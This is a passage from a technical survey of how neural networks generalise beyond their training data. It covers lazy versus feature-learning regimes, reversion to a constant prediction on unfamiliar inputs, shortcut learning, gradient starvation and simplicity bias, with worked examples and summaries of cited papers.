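where φ is the angle in degrees between x and the first axis. At a probe input where x₁ = 1 and each of the other 99 inputs is +1 or −1, φ is 84.3 and the prediction is only 0.064. The other inputs matter because they change the angle.

The interpolant with the smallest variation norm is |x₁|, which equals 1 at the same probe input. Each hidden unit can be above zero on only one of the two examples, and for a given strength it contributes most when its weight vector points directly at that example. Two units, one pointing each way along the first axis, therefore fit both examples with the smallest variation norm.

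The other 99 inputs never vary in training. Ignoring them helps if the true rule is |x₁|, but not if the rule also depends on any of them.

Gradient descent comes close to this solution if the weights start small enough. While the outputs are near zero, a unit's hidden weight on x₁ and its output weight each grow at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. The weights on the other 99 inputs receive no gradient and keep their starting values. If the weight on x₁ grows a hundredfold, the unit ends up about 100 times as sensitive to x₁ as to any other input. In the kernel regime no weight changes much, so the unit remains about equally sensitive to all 100 inputs.

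Exponential growth also magnifies differences between features. Suppose the correlations of two features with the label are 1 and ½, and the network multiplies each feature by the product of two weights, all starting at 0.01. If each pair of weights grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its feature's correlation, the weights in the first pair reach 1 when those in the second reach 0.1. The features then contribute to the output in a ratio of 100 to 1, while in the kernel regime the ratio early in training would be 2 to 1. If the first feature is enough to fit the labels, the errors disappear before the second pair has grown much. Simon and colleagues describe this tendency to learn one component at a time as a recurring result for networks that start with small weights.

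### What stays linear

In both regimes, the output of a finite ReLU network is a straight line far enough out along any ray. When the network learns its own features, the slope no longer comes from the kernel at the start of training, and the bends can be much farther out.

For example, suppose training gives a hidden unit a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.01 on x₂. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ falls from zero, the unit switches off only when x₂ reaches −100. With equal weights on both inputs, it would switch off at −1. A network that has learned to ignore an input can therefore keep ignoring it well beyond the training range but respond to it at more extreme values. No general formula gives the final slopes of a network that learns features, because they depend on the whole course of training.

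### Testing the regimes on unseen inputs

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) compares the two regimes on a task whose inputs are the cosine and sine of two angles. The label is an exclusive or (XOR): it is 1 if exactly one of the two sines is positive. The training data excluded a patch of angle pairs. A network with 100 hidden units and small starting weights gave the right answers in the patch, while one with large starting weights did not.

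The learned weights suggest why. The network with small starting weights gave almost no weight to the cosines, which do not affect the label. It therefore represents an angle θ and 180° − θ almost identically, because they have the same sine, and can correctly label a missing pair of angles if training included the pair's mirror image. The lazy network kept a random mixture of all four inputs, so a missing pair and its mirror image had different representations. Brandon and colleagues found the same pattern when the label was 1 only if both sines were positive. They show these results as maps of the networks' outputs and do not give accuracies for the patch.

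#### Same or different?

Tong and Pehlevan studied a task in which a network judges whether two symbols, each a list of d random numbers, are identical. Training uses only L different symbols, and every test pair uses new ones. The new symbols come from the same random process, but they lie outside the support of the training data because training pairs are drawn only from the L symbols.

Four ReLU units are enough for a good solution. If S(z) is the sum of the entries of a symbol z, they can compute

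|S(z) + S(z′)| − ρ|S(z) − S(z′)|

for a large number ρ. If the two symbols are the same, the second term is zero and the result is positive. If they are different, the result is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% for ρ = 10. None of this depends on which symbols appeared in training.

Tong and Pehlevan give evidence that feature learning leads to solutions of this type. They proved that a network with the largest margin compares the two symbols in this way, but only for a squaring activation, fixed output weights and unlimited training symbols. For ReLU networks, they used an approximate calculation that predicts an accuracy on new symbols of

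½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With five training symbols this gives about 97%, whatever the value of d. In simulations, the networks with γ = 1 agreed closely with the formula.

Tong and Pehlevan proved that the error in the kernel regime is at most of order exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of training symbols. The number of symbols needed for a given accuracy therefore grows no faster than d², which is 4,096 for d = 64. This is an upper limit, so the theorem alone does not show that networks in this regime need that many. But in simulations with γ = 0.00001, the number needed grew with d in a way consistent with the formula.

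The advantage extended to simple images. In one test, the network had to judge whether two blocks of black and white squares had the same pattern. In another, it had to judge whether two shapes made of five squares were the same apart from rotation. In both, networks with more feature learning needed fewer training patterns or shapes to succeed on new ones. Enlarging the blank background made networks with less feature learning much worse. It did not affect the networks with the most feature learning in the first test, and affected them only slightly in the second.

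#### Different solutions with different starting weights

Networks that learn features can still reach different solutions from the same training data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 128. All the networks sorted lists of that length almost perfectly. Some used both attention layers and sorted much longer lists too, while others used only the first and failed on longer lists.

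The relative size of the two layers' starting weights determined which solution a network found. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of 100 runs used both layers. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so learns first, which leaves the second layer little to learn if the first solves the task alone.

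The solutions differ on lists whose numbers are close together. Networks that used one layer could not sort consecutive numbers even at the training length of 16, but random lists of that length rarely test this. Longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps, so the weakness matters more. Using more of the network does not always help, though. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the networks that used only one layer did better than the others on longer lists.

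### How much a network learns and how useful it is

A network's representations can change a lot without the network learning anything useful. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 with either the true labels or shuffled ones, and measured how far the NTK moved from its initial value. It moved about as far in both cases, although shuffled labels contain nothing that would help classify new images.

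On the staircase functions, the kernel moved more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 training examples. But rescaling the network's output with γ = 0.01 removed this difference and hardly affected the test error. Göring and colleagues therefore distinguish the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features, which they measure by how far the network's test error falls below its NTK predictor's. A network can also do well with little change to its kernel if the initial kernel already suits the task.

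This is consistent with the benefits of feature learning in the XOR and same-different experiments, where features that helped fit the training labels also worked on the unseen inputs. With shuffled labels, the network adapts its features to chance patterns in the training set. Göring and colleagues tested only on new inputs from the training distribution, but their point applies at least as strongly to inputs outside its support, where a feature that helped in training may be useless.

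### When learned features do harm

Features suited to one set of classes can discard information that other classes need. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of feature learning. They then kept the last hidden layer's representations fixed and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As feature learning increased, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at a richness setting of around 0.1, then dropped sharply at around 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, and on corrupted versions of them, continued to improve, so neither test would have revealed this drop.

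This experiment measures how much useful information a linear classifier can extract from the representations. It does not test the original network's predictions on unfamiliar images, because the new classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 labels. In the networks with the most feature learning, the activations for each new class were more spread out relative to their centre's distance from zero, which made the classes harder to separate.

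Tong and Pehlevan found a similar limit in a test of direct predictions. Their networks judged whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, and were tested on classes absent from training. More feature learning usually helped, but the network with the most feature learning did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted to individual training images, since the task is complex and the number of images and classes was limited.

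Feature learning can also erase what a network learned earlier. Graldi and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR10. When the networks trained on all the classes together, more feature learning always reduced the test error. When they trained on groups of classes one after another, average performance was best with the strength of feature learning, γ, at about 0.1, where 1 is the muP setting. Above that, the networks forgot the earlier groups much more. Strong feature learning helped only when successive tasks were very similar.

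Feature learning can reduce accuracy even when the data distribution does not change. Graldi and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Petrini and colleagues that feature learning can make fully connected networks rely on too few features and generalise worse. An intermediate amount of feature learning may therefore work best, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in some cases where a network trains on one task and then adapts to another.

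## When deep networks fall back to a constant prediction

A network that learns its own features responds strongly to some patterns in its inputs and weakly to everything else, so an input that contains none of those patterns may hardly affect the output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that this often happens with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs and text. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions approach a constant close to the optimal constant solution, their term for the best prediction possible without using the input.

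### The best constant guess

If the training labels are y₁, …, yₙ and ℓ is the loss on one example, the optimal constant solution is the value c that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The constant prediction with the lowest average loss gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. For 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 birds, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average loss is 0.90. Equal probabilities would have a loss of 1.10, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have a loss of 1.85.

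With squared loss, the best constant prediction is the mean training label. If a network estimates ages and the training labels are 20, 30 and 70, the best constant is 40. For networks that also predict a standard deviation, the best constants are the mean and standard deviation of the labels, here 40 and 21.6.

The constant prediction has low confidence when the classes are about equally common, but if 99% of the training labels belong to one class, it predicts that class with 99% confidence.

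### Evidence from eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a small Transformer on a dataset of Amazon reviews. The losses were cross-entropy, squared loss and the loss for predicting a mean and standard deviation. They repeated each training run five times. The test inputs included sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, skin photographs from other countries and reviews by other customers.

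To score how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the optimal constant, for all three losses and both kinds of network. Networks that predicted a standard deviation predicted larger ones on unusual inputs, so their outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

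The score measures how distinguishable two sets are, which is not quite the same as how unfamiliar the inputs are. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set with only one kind of training image would also get a high score. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images, because they kept only the Amazon test reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could move the average prediction towards the constant.

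### Why the signal shrinks

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's representation φ by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, called biases. After training, W typically responds strongly to only a few directions in φ. Kang and colleagues found that representations of rotated digits and noisy photographs had a smaller share of their length in those directions than representations of ordinary test images. Wφ was therefore smaller in the later layers, and the difference grew from layer to layer. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, so that only the biases affected the output, the network's prediction was close to the optimal constant. These patterns also appeared in networks with layer normalisation.

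If each of three layers passes on 80% of the signal from a familiar image but only 40% of the signal from an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar signal ends up an eighth as strong as the familiar one. In the example with cats, dogs and birds, let the final biases be the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a familiar image adds 6 to the dog score, the network gives "dog" a probability of 99.4%. An unfamiliar image adds an eighth as much, 0.75, which gives 45% cat, 48% dog and 7% bird. With no signal, the probabilities are the class frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%.

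Kang and colleagues also offer a theorem for a simplified case. It covers deep ReLU networks without biases that separate two classes, and inputs of length at most 1. Training uses an exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, and must reach the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. The theorem also assumes that a smaller network with bounded weights can achieve this margin. It then identifies one important direction in each layer. If the representations of unusual inputs have an average component of at most ε along that direction in some layer, the average size of the output is at most about

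C(ε + r).

Here C bounds how much the whole network can magnify its input, and r bounds the ratio of a weight matrix's overall size to its strongest response. Neither can be less than 1, so the theorem's bound on the output is never below the margin of 1 that the training examples reach. The theorem therefore does not prove that unusual inputs produce smaller outputs than familiar ones. It also only assumes that unusual inputs miss the important direction, so the case for the mechanism rests on the experiments.

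### Larger inputs and unfamiliar content

These results are compatible with the linear growth and rising confidence of ReLU networks described earlier, because those effects come from scaling up an input, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. In a network without biases, scaling the input scales each layer's representation by the same factor and leaves its direction unchanged, so the weights respond to the same share of it. Replacing the content of a photograph changes the representation's direction, and so can change that share, while the pixel values stay within their usual range.

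Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) draw the same distinction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They point out that magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional plot, but is seldom a concern with images because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues give the same reason why their theorem does not directly apply to images.

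Linear growth and reversion to a constant can work against each other. The unfamiliar image in the example adds 0.75 to the dog score. If its pixels could be eight times as bright, and the hidden layers had no biases, it would add 6 and the network would again be 99.4% confident. Linear growth is the better prediction for a sensor whose readings can exceed the training range, and reversion to a constant is the better prediction for a new kind of photograph.

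*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference partly to architecture, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and normalisation layers limit the size of representations. These limits explain why outputs stay bounded, but not why they approach the best constant, since a classifier that gives one class 100% probability is also bounded. In one of the paper's experiments, a network with an S-shaped activation learned x² on inputs from −3 to 3. Outside that range, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the average of x² over the training range is 3.

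### Choosing a cautious constant

Falling back to a constant prediction can hide a failure. Rocha and colleagues warn that people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value than a wildly wrong one. But developers can choose a loss function for which the best constant prediction is a safe action.

Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The system chose the answer with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the system abstains under the best constant prediction. If an unusual input produces a fraction s of the normal signal, the predicted reward for its most likely class is roughly −3.5 + 4.5s, and the system abstains when s falls below about 0.78.

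On four image datasets, these systems abstained more often as the inputs became more unusual. They earned much more reward than standard classifiers on unusual inputs and about the same on ordinary ones. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The standard classifiers had no rule for abstaining, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier that abstained below 80% confidence would have done as well.

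*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class gets the highest probability when almost any input is scaled up far enough.

### Unusual inputs with familiar features

The fallback fails when an unusual input still produces a strong signal. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network, are one example. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits produced larger representations than ordinary digits throughout the network, and that the network's predictions for them were farther from the optimal constant.

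Another exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

More generally, suppose a representation is au + bv, where the next layer responds to direction u and ignores direction v. If an unusual input has a normal value of a, the network makes its normal confident prediction, however large b is. A system trained to abstain would not abstain in this case.

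Falling back to a constant prediction fits the familiarity hypothesis, proposed by Dietterich and Guyer in 2022, that classifiers recognise novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports supporting evidence. For a system trained on CIFAR10, photographs from other datasets were harder to detect as unfamiliar when resized than when cropped, since cropping disrupts the image's overall structure. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small learned weights discard information that could separate known from unknown classes. Their detector improved on earlier methods by using features from both before and after the weights are applied.

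Pearce and colleagues estimated how much overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images matters. They trained residual networks on each of five image datasets and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify images from the other four. On average, a random unfamiliar image received a more uncertain prediction than a random familiar one 88.4% of the time. Of the remaining 11.6 percentage points, they attributed 7.4 to unfamiliar images whose final-layer features resembled those of training images, and 4.2 mainly to unfamiliar images that fell in regions of high confidence. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned reached 99.7%, but on a different group of datasets, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

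### Later tests, including language models

Later work on image classifiers supports parts of the mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that, in a network trained on CIFAR10, photographs of house numbers had representations closer to zero than CIFAR10 images did. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives formal evidence that the features of unfamiliar inputs become perpendicular to those of training inputs, and analyses the role of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

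Evidence from large language models is mixed. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the final representations of models with up to about 70 billion parameters concentrated in fewer dimensions when questions were harder or contexts longer. This resembles a weaker response to unfamiliar inputs, but the paper's main measure, the share of a representation's squared length in its largest entries, does not change if the whole representation shrinks.

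Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, found that a layer can amplify the signal instead of shrinking it, so shrinkage is not universal. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on mathematics, one early layer typically lengthened representations by a factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on questions about religion. Removing selected layers raised the model's accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1% on a set of school mathematics questions unlike its fine-tuning data, but no removal helped on the kind of problem it had trained on. These results do not refute the hypothesis that predictions approach a constant, because Llama models normalise representations before later layers use them, and neither Sharma and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues measured how close predictions came to a constant.

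Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions with four answer options, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached the same split. When all four letters were equally common, predictions approached an even split across the four. The model thus fell back to the constant prediction that best fit the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, rather than the training data as a whole.

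Developers can control this constant prediction through training labels or rewards. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not produce this pattern. In reinforcement learning, changing the reward for abstaining had a similar effect. A correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned −3, and to abstain when abstaining earned 0.

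A learned signal of familiarity can also lead a language model to answer or abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in models' representations that indicate whether a person or film is familiar. Changing the representations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused.

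## Which of two coinciding features a network relies on

Several features of an input often predict the training labels equally well. In shortcut learning, a model relies on an easily learned proxy instead of the intended feature. Even a linear model with two inputs can do this, and for such a model one can calculate how much data on which the two features disagree would correct it, and how quickly.

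### A linear example

Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and two features both equal y in every training example, but the first is multiplied by 3 before it enters a linear model. The training inputs are y(3, 1), and any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolant has weights (0.3, 0.1), which also give the largest margin of any weights of the same length. At the probe input (3, −1), where the features disagree, the model outputs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sign matches the first feature.

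If the first feature is a times as large as the second, the output at (a, −1) is (a² − 1)/(a² + 1). This is 0.98 for a = 10 and zero for a = 1, when the features are equally large. A different loss function would not change the preference for the larger feature, because every gradient is a multiple of (a, 1), so training from zero keeps the weights proportional to (a, 1).

If the training set also contains examples with inputs y(−3, 1), in which only the second feature matches the label, a margin of 1 requires both 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Adding these inequalities gives w₂ ≥ 1, so the maximum-margin solution is (0, 1), however few conflicting examples there are.

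Training may take a long time to reach (0, 1). Let ε be the fraction of conflicting examples, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The error then has two components, which shrink at rates of about 10 and 3.6ε. The first shrinks quickly, bringing the weights near (0.3, 0.1), where the output on a conflicting example with label 1 is −0.8. The weights then move slowly towards (0, 1). If 1% of the examples conflict, the output on the common examples reaches 90% of its target after about 0.25 units of time (steps multiplied by step size), but the model gets the conflicting examples wrong until about time 16. If one example in 10,000 conflicts, it gets them wrong until about time 1,600.

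With the logistic loss, the first weight approaches log((1 − ε)/ε)/6, which is 0.77 for ε = 1%, while the second keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The direction of the weights therefore approaches (0, 1) extremely slowly.

In noisier data, the preference can be permanent. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained with squared loss on inputs that form clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight in the direction of a cluster that contains a fraction p of the data is

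p/(v + p),

where v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.90 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With v = 0.001, both weights are at least 0.98. These weights minimise the loss over the whole distribution, so neither longer training nor more data from the same source would change them.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that the linear example mixes with its choice of scale. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

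In their synthetic data, each input has 100 dimensions and contains two hidden features, the intended one and a proxy. Each feature is multiplied by its own scale and placed along its own random direction, and a larger scale makes the proxy more available. The intended feature predicts the label 90% of the time. They tested each trained network on 900 probe inputs covering all combinations of the two features. They then scored, from −1 to 1, how much more the network's decisions followed the proxy than the statistically best classifier's did.

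When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. Some relied more on a proxy that was less predictive than the intended feature, if it was available enough. With a proxy that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large, deeper networks were more biased towards it. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones, which were close to unbiased.

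This differs from the linear example because the features there never disagreed in training. Here each feature is sometimes wrong, so the two disagree on some training examples, and the best linear fit can undo a change in a feature's scale by dividing its weight by the same factor.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks in the kernel regime, assuming tightly clustered classes and replacing the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to the scale of each feature and proved that the two sensitivities are always equal for a linear network. This theorem does not show that a linear network relies equally on both features. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so in their calculation a change of scale can only multiply the whole function by a constant. With the scales of the linear example,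 that eigenfunction is proportional to 3x₁ + x₂, which still favours the first feature.

For a ReLU network, the difference between the sensitivities has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is therefore more sensitive to the more available one. A predictivity of 85% corresponds to μ = 1.04 and one of 90% to μ = 1.28, so the less predictive feature wins once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size, since the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards.

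Availability also affects image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues trained a residual network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was much larger, the network favoured its colour even if that was less predictive than the square's. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on these birds.

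### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can prevent a network from ever learning the other, because examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to the gradient. Under the cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. With two classes, an example with a margin of 5 contributes only 0.7% of the maximum.

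*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that when every example in a class has one feature and only some have a second, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. The paper named this effect gradient starvation.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when a network in the kernel regime is trained on two classes with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that the features overlap slightly in the training examples, because features that never occur in the same example do not compete.

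In one demonstration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units separated two groups of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods and a different optimiser failed to restore the curved boundary.

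Pezeshki and colleagues restored it by replacing the penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. This keeps the network from becoming so confident on some examples that they stop contributing to the gradient. Spectral decoupling cannot help when the features agree in every training example, as they do at the start of the linear example, because the weights can then move in only one direction. Lim and colleagues show that even with this penalty, the proxy can still dominate a linear network's decisions when the data vary within clusters. Gradient starvation is therefore only part of the explanation for shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it can also be useful, because a network that learns only the strongest feature is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the rest.

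### How extreme the preference can be

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on features that differ in simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. The simplest feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

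One way to test whether a network uses a feature is to randomise it, replacing its value in each test input with its value from a randomly chosen input. Networks trained with one simple feature and many 5-slab features relied entirely on the simple one. Randomising the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The same networks could learn the 5-slab features perfectly if the simple feature was absent.

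The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the others. In one dataset, it could classify only 95% of inputs correctly, while each of the other features, which had seven slabs, could classify all of them. The networks' test accuracy was about 95%, and it fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature. The networks' training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions individually without learning the more accurate rule.

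Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in standard image classifiers. Each picture combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, and all the classifiers they tested used only the digit. One of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many pure-noise inputs. After a fixed number of steps, the test error is close to zero, and the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the 3-slab feature by a factor of at least order √d, where d is the number of inputs.

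In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended this to a much broader class of data. They assume that the features are independent within each class, and that exactly one of them can separate the classes with a single threshold and a sufficient margin. If training converges, an infinitely wide two-layer network that learns its own features ends up depending only on that feature, however many others could also separate the classes.

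Their experiments on photographs show a less extreme preference. They trained small networks on the 2,048 features of a pretrained image classifier, then looked for a few directions in this feature space that determined the predictions. On Waterbirds, when they combined one photograph's values along three such directions with another's values along all the rest, the network predicted the first photograph's label with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for intact photographs. On a dataset with ten classes, they kept ten directions and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 75.9%, so the remaining directions had some influence. A new network trained without the kept directions was also highly accurate, so the first network had neglected useful information.

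### Whether feature learning strengthens the preference

In the linear example, feature learning makes the network rely even more on the first feature. Suppose each of the two weights is the product of two parameters that start at 0.01, as in the earlier example of features that grow exponentially. The parameters for the first feature grow three times as fast as those for the second. Training ends with weights of about (0.333, 0.0015), and the output at the probe input (3, −1) is 0.997 instead of 0.8.

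George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained copies of the same network in the feature-learning and lazy regimes and compared them at equal progress. Both learned easy examples first, but the difference in speed between easy and difficult examples was larger with feature learning. When 15% of the CIFAR10 training labels were wrong, the feature-learning network concentrated on the correctly labelled images for longer, and its best test loss was lower. They report the same tendency when the easy examples are those in which a proxy matches the label. The preference for easy examples that helps a network disregard wrong labels can therefore also slow its learning from examples that contradict a proxy.

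LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that SGD favours a proxy over the intended rule in a two-layer ReLU network that learns its own features. Each input is a list of d numbers equal to +1 or −1. Under the intended rule, the label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is the proxy, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The proxy's weights grow exponentially at first. The network then becomes confident on the examples in which the proxy is right, which weakens the gradient for the intended rule.

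If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the proxy is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly enough data and training to learn the intended rule if the proxy were absent. The theorem applies only to that point in training and does not rule out later improvement. When λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule. The network still keeps the proxy in a separate group of hidden units.

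Lazy networks also have the bias. Morwani and colleagues proved this for a narrower class of data, in which the simple feature is at least seven times as large as the others. On Waterbirds, their lazy network depended mainly on six directions, and their feature-learning network on three. They used a different method to find the directions in each network, so the comparison is only approximate.

Feature learning had the opposite effect in Tong and Pehlevan's same-different task, where the lazy networks relied on statistical associations in the training data. Feature learning tends to strengthen whichever feature gains an early advantage, so it increases reliance on a proxy if the proxy has that advantage and reduces it if the intended feature does.

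### Why equally accurate runs differ

A small advantage for one feature may not decide the outcome, because the starting weights also matter. The earlier linear example with parameter pairs shows this when both features are on the same scale. If the parameters for the first feature start at 0.02 and those for the second at 0.01, the final weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the output at the probe input (1, −1) is 0.6. Swapping the starting values changes the output to −0.6. Both runs fit the training data perfectly but rely mainly on different features at the probe.

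If the first feature is three times as large, the same two random initialisations give outputs of 0.998 and 0.988 at (3, −1). The choice of initialisation then makes almost no difference, because the first feature's advantage is too great.

Experiments have found both kinds of behaviour. The BERT models and image classifiers described at the start were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but varied widely on unusual inputs. A near tie between two features seems especially likely in the small language models that mostly followed either the grammatical rule or the word-order rule.

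Shah and colleagues found that an average of several independently trained networks still did not use the more complex features, because every network relied on the same simple one. Morwani and colleagues found that independently trained networks made almost the same mistakes. In pairs of networks trained on Waterbirds, the less accurate network correctly classified only about 3% of the examples that the more accurate one got wrong. This rose to 15% when they removed the first network's main directions from the second network's training data. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the intended feature, since a highly available proxy also makes runs agree.

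### When sparse rules generalise

The sparsity theory of Aaronson and colleagues assumes that inputs come already divided into features, that simpler rules depend on fewer features, and that the training and test distributions overlap on the features that matter.

Suppose there are n features, and the true rule uses at most k of them. Let V be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on k features. The theorem requires a number of training examples of order

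[(V + k log n)/ε] log(1/(δε)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed rule that uses at most k features and fits the training data errs on at most a fraction ε of test inputs. This holds for any test distribution in which the features used by the true rule or the learned rule have the same joint distribution as in training. There are at most 2k such features, and the others can change in any way. Whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, so they disagree equally often on both distributions. The classical theorem bounds how often they disagree on the training distribution, so it also bounds the test error.

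Not knowing which features matter only slightly increases the number of examples needed. Increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the term k log n. If the distributions overlap without matching exactly, a version of the theorem still applies but requires more examples.

Sparsity, however, does not determine which of two coinciding features a network relies on. In the linear example, "follow the first feature" and "follow the second" each use one feature and fit the training data equally well. If the second is the true rule and a network learns the first, the guarantee covers only test distributions in which the two features still coincide. Simplicity likewise does not determine which goal an agent learns in a game where the coin is always at the end of the level, since reaching the coin and reaching the end are both simple goals.

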